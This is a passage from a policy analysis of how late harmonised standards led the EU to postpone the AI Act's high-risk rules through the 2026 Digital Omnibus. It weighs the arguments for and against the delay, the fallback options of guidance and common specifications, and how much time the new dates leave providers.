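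There is also evidence that early scrutiny saves time. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials' presence in the committee helps identify problems that would otherwise have led to rejection or further revision. In autumn 2025 the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft before public enquiry and asked for improvements, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The rewrite contributed to the draft's delay, but repairing the standard after adoption would probably have taken longer. EN 18286, which went through every stage, was also cited much faster than the average harmonised standard. However, the Commission had strong reasons to hurry with this standard, so the consensus process doesn't fully explain the speed.

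These savings come from involving the Commission early, so they are weak evidence on whether more participants from companies, unions or consumer groups would prevent rejections. Publishing minutes and affiliations would take very little of the drafters' time. The Commission objects to it on grounds of confidentiality, commercial interests and the independence of private bodies, not delay. CEN and CENELEC could therefore accept much of what Corporate Europe Observatory wants without delaying the standards.

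The project leaders want to return to the ordinary consensus process, while CEN and CENELEC defend making exceptions to it in an emergency. Brown wants the EU to rely more on existing international standards, although the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 shows that this approach has limits. The Commission has chosen to check drafts earlier.

Early checks and time limits on comments look like better remedies than skipping the later vote, because most of the requested standards stalled before they reached public enquiry. Skipping the vote is useful only for a draft that is nearly right. If JTC 21 published a standard with known faults and began revising it at once, some companies could still be implementing the first edition when the second came out.

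## The dispute over delaying the law

Even if the Technical Boards' measures of October 2025 had met their target, the standards would have come after August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. That left open whether to postpone the law's dates, a question governments and companies had been pressing since the spring.

### From late standards to "stop the clock"

At first the Commission played down the problem. In April 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). He conceded that standards would make compliance much easier and said the Commission might offer temporary alternatives.

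Poland raised the idea of a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic asked for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Polish plan copied the short "stop the clock" law that the EU had just used to postpone sustainability reporting obligations it had already adopted, Pinsent Masons (2025) explain. The Commission did not rule this out. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said she would decide by the end of August if standards and guidelines were not going to be ready in time, RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reports.

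In early July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Mercedes-Benz asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose AI models as well as the high-risk rules, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Late standards can't justify pausing the general-purpose obligations. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission had never asked for standards on general-purpose models, and it still hadn't by October 2026. The executives' broader complaint was that complex regulation put "Europe's AI ambitions at risk", and the late standards gave them a concrete argument for a delay they wanted anyway.

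The Commission refused to pause the law on 4 July. Regnier said "there is no stop the clock" and that the deadlines were set in law, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). In mid-September, the calls for a pause were joined by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had made simplification a priority in Brussels. On 22 September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This was a narrower denial than Regnier's because it left room to postpone some of the rules. Six days before Volman spoke, the Commission had opened a consultation on amending its digital laws.

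On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The change of course had more than one cause. The Commission cited its consultations, in which several business representatives had asked for later dates. In October the heads of state and government had also called for swift simplification of digital law. The Boards' new target probably mattered too. Until October the Commission could still hope for standards before August 2026, but after that even the standards bodies were planning for a later date.

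### The case for postponing

Article 15 requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to make that software appropriately accurate. Without a standard, the company has to choose its own metric and threshold and build its testing and documentation around them. If the standard later sets different rules for choosing them, the company may have to redo much of this work. Implementing a standard also takes months, so publishing it shortly before the start date would do little to help providers.

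Small firms are the least able to bear this cost. SME United, which represents them, wanted the start date linked to the availability of standards and official guidance, according to Maria Niestadt's briefing for the Parliament's research service, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked for a full year between the arrival of the standards and the start of the rules.

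Waiting also serves the public interest, because authorities in 27 countries might read the general articles differently. The legislators cited this risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" as a reason to have support ready in time.

### The case for keeping the dates

Regnier's remark about voluntary standards is also the basis of the case against delay. Articles 9 to 15 bind providers whether or not a standard exists, and a company that can't yet show that its hiring software is accurate and fair arguably shouldn't be selling it.

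Shortly before the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called in a public letter for a halt to "any attempts to reopen the GDPR, ePrivacy framework, AI Act" and similar protections. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later described the wider package as "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and criticised the delay specifically. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also objected to the delay. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech warned that the changes would weaken "the already weak transparency requirements for high risk systems". Niestadt reports all of these statements, most of which concern the whole package. The text of the law offered the groups a stronger argument against the delay.

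The 16-month postponement leaves some people unprotected for much longer than 16 months, because Article 111(2) of the Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that if one unit is on the market by then, all units of the same type and model are exempt. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers or banks have no such deadline. Frequent updates will eventually bring many systems under the rules.

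Postponing the law also rewards those who were late to prepare and gives nothing to companies that were ready on time. National governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act, then voted in the Council for a delay that their lateness had helped to justify.

The Commission estimated that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing in its proposal that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But keeping the dates and providing a substitute for the standards was an obvious alternative.

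### Guidance or common specifications

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications when adequate harmonised standards are missing. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from following harmonised standards. Guidance is quicker to produce and shows companies how the Commission interprets the law, but it gives no presumption of conformity. In the consultation, small firms asked for more guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

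In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider only if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it judged inadequate. The Commission said it preferred standardisation because the process captures the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. That preference is reasonable, and Commission officials writing their own specifications would have faced the same shortage of settled test methods as JTC 21. But the policy left no substitute with legal effect for standards that were late rather than inadequate.

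The promised guidance was also slow to arrive. In November 2025 the Commission listed twelve sets of guidelines in preparation, including ones on which systems count as high-risk and on how to meet the requirements. Four months later the Parliament's two lead negotiators said guidelines were among the things still late, in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. One of them, Arba Kokalari, said companies "need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". The regulation of July 2026 lists delays to "alternative guidance" among the causes of the postponement.

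That regulation does set dates for two pieces of guidance. The Commission must explain how the Act fits with product safety law by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for Annex I systems begin. Its guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. Denmark had asked for guidance at least six months ahead, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

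Keeping the original dates and providing good guidance would have been a serious option in 2025. By spring 2026 it was a much weaker one, because much of the guidance was still missing.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started only after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available (clause reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). Annex III systems would have had six months from that decision and Annex I systems twelve. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would still have started on the final dates.

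Under the proposal, the support could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown by publishing guidelines and declaring them adequate.

| | Act of 2024 | Proposal of November 2025 | Regulation of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
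| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Effect of late standards on the start | None | Could delay it until the final date | None |

The Council and the Parliament both dropped the link in March 2026 and kept only the final dates. The Parliament's committees wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the proposal, a provider planning for 2027 would not have known whether it had six months left or eighteen. Ireland and Denmark preferred fixed dates, as did CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. The small firms and telecommunications companies that had wanted a guarantee of standards first did not get one.

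They probably lost little. To start the Annex III rules before the final date, the Commission would have had to take its decision before 2 June 2027. The full set of standards is very unlikely to be ready by then, so the final date would almost certainly have applied anyway, unless the Commission had been willing to rely on guidelines.

The Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. Finland had warned in February that companies needed notice "well before August 2026". The postponement was meant to provide certainty, but cautious companies had to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably move.

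### How much the standards explain

In recital 2 of the regulation, the legislators attribute the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late standards and to delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. They don't say how much each contributed. The Parliament's committees mentioned only the standards in their March announcement, whereas Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission blamed slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time.

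The late standards explain most of the postponement for Annex III systems. If the standards had been ready but the authorities had not, most providers of these systems could still have prepared, because they assess their own conformity. Enforcement would have been weak at first, but weak enforcement is no reason to relieve providers of their duties. Without the standards, providers would have lacked the technical detail they were asking for even if the authorities had been ready.

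The late standards explain less of the delay for products covered by Annex I. Many of these products, such as medical devices, need approval from an outside assessment body, and a shortage of such bodies can keep a product off the market even when the standards are finished.

The omnibus also softens the duty to train staff in AI, extends small-firm privileges to larger companies and takes machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The delay in the standards doesn't explain these changes. Nor did the Commission base the length of the postponement on JTC 21's timetable, at least in the published text, where it justifies the new dates only by the need for "adaptation and implementation".

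### What happened with radio equipment

The main disagreement is over whether the Act could have worked without standards. The closest precedent is the set of cybersecurity rules in the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which apply to internet-connected devices, including many toys and wearables. A manufacturer may assess its own product against those rules only if it applies harmonised standards that the Commission has cited. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. According to Smith, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment before the Commission cited the relevant standards, the EN 18031 series, in 2025.

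The precedent gives some support to the case for postponing, since preparing without standards was possible but costly. It doesn't show what happens when such rules apply without standards, because the Commission delayed the start by a year, to August 2025, and cited the standards about six months before the new date.

The comparison also fits only some AI systems. Like the radio manufacturers, providers of biometric systems need an outside assessment body if there are no standards. With no standards and few designated bodies, these providers might have no lawful way to sell their products. Some Annex I manufacturers face a similar problem where product law allows self-assessment only on the basis of harmonised standards.

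A provider of hiring or credit-scoring software, by contrast, may assess its own system with or without standards. Without them, it would have faced more work and legal risk in August 2026, but it could still have entered the market. Smith mentions that when harmonised standards for medical devices were late, manufacturers could use other standards that represented the state of the art. AI providers have fewer alternatives, although they could have used parts of the international standards and the published drafts.

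The law could therefore have applied on time to most Annex III systems, though at considerable cost, especially to small providers. The evidence better supports postponing it for biometrics and for products that need outside assessment than for every high-risk system.

### How much time the new dates leave

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its public enquiry to its citation. The table applies that pace to drafts entering enquiry on three different dates. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because other drafts may be harder to finish or may take the shorter route without a formal vote.

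| Enquiry opens | Citation at the pace of EN 18286 | Time left before Annex III rules | Time left before Annex I rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 (risk management and cybersecurity) | 21 April 2027 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 1 July 2026 (hypothetical draft) | 15 June 2027 | 5½ months | 13½ months |
| 18 December 2026 (hypothetical draft) | 2 December 2027 | None | 8 months |

A draft that entered enquiry in mid-2026 would leave providers of Annex III systems slightly less than the 6 to 12 months they need to implement one standard. Any draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 would be too late to be cited before the rules begin. Since providers need all the standards together, the slowest draft determines how much time they have.

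The result depends heavily on how long the Commission takes to cite a standard. It cited EN 18286 unusually quickly, but if it took the average 1.2 years after adoption to cite the hypothetical July draft, the citation would come in May 2028, almost six months after the Annex III rules had started.

These figures partly support Raposo's (2026) argument in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", since much of the extra time will go to the drafters and the Commission rather than to providers. Her own objection, however, is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is too harsh for Annex I, where the regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, but the core requirements for most Annex III systems are unchanged.

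The regulation also creates more work for the standards bodies. In recital 21, the legislators ask the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety law. The drafters are to base these on standards already cited under both sets of rules, but only one AI Act standard has been cited so far. Even if the Commission made the request in December 2026 and the work took the average 3.1 years, the new standards would arrive in early 2030, well after the Annex I rules begin.

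### Tying legal dates to standards

A fixed start date puts the risk of late standards on providers, while making the rules wait for the standards shifts that risk to the people the law is meant to protect. Waiting also gives companies that dislike the rules a reason to slow the drafting. The Commission's proposal limited that incentive by setting final dates, but it left everyone uncertain until then about when the rules would apply.

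A better arrangement would combine a fixed date with a fallback that takes effect well before it. For example, the law could require the Commission to publish common specifications nine months before that date for any requirement that still lacked a cited standard. The 2026 regulation contains a similar fallback for machinery. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's and receive the presumption of conformity under machinery law.

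The high-risk rules themselves have no such fallback. Recital 40 says the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place "in due time", but sets no date and no consequence. If the standards are late again, the legislators can let the rules start without them or postpone the rules a second time. The first postponement took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027, a few days before CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the standard on risk management.
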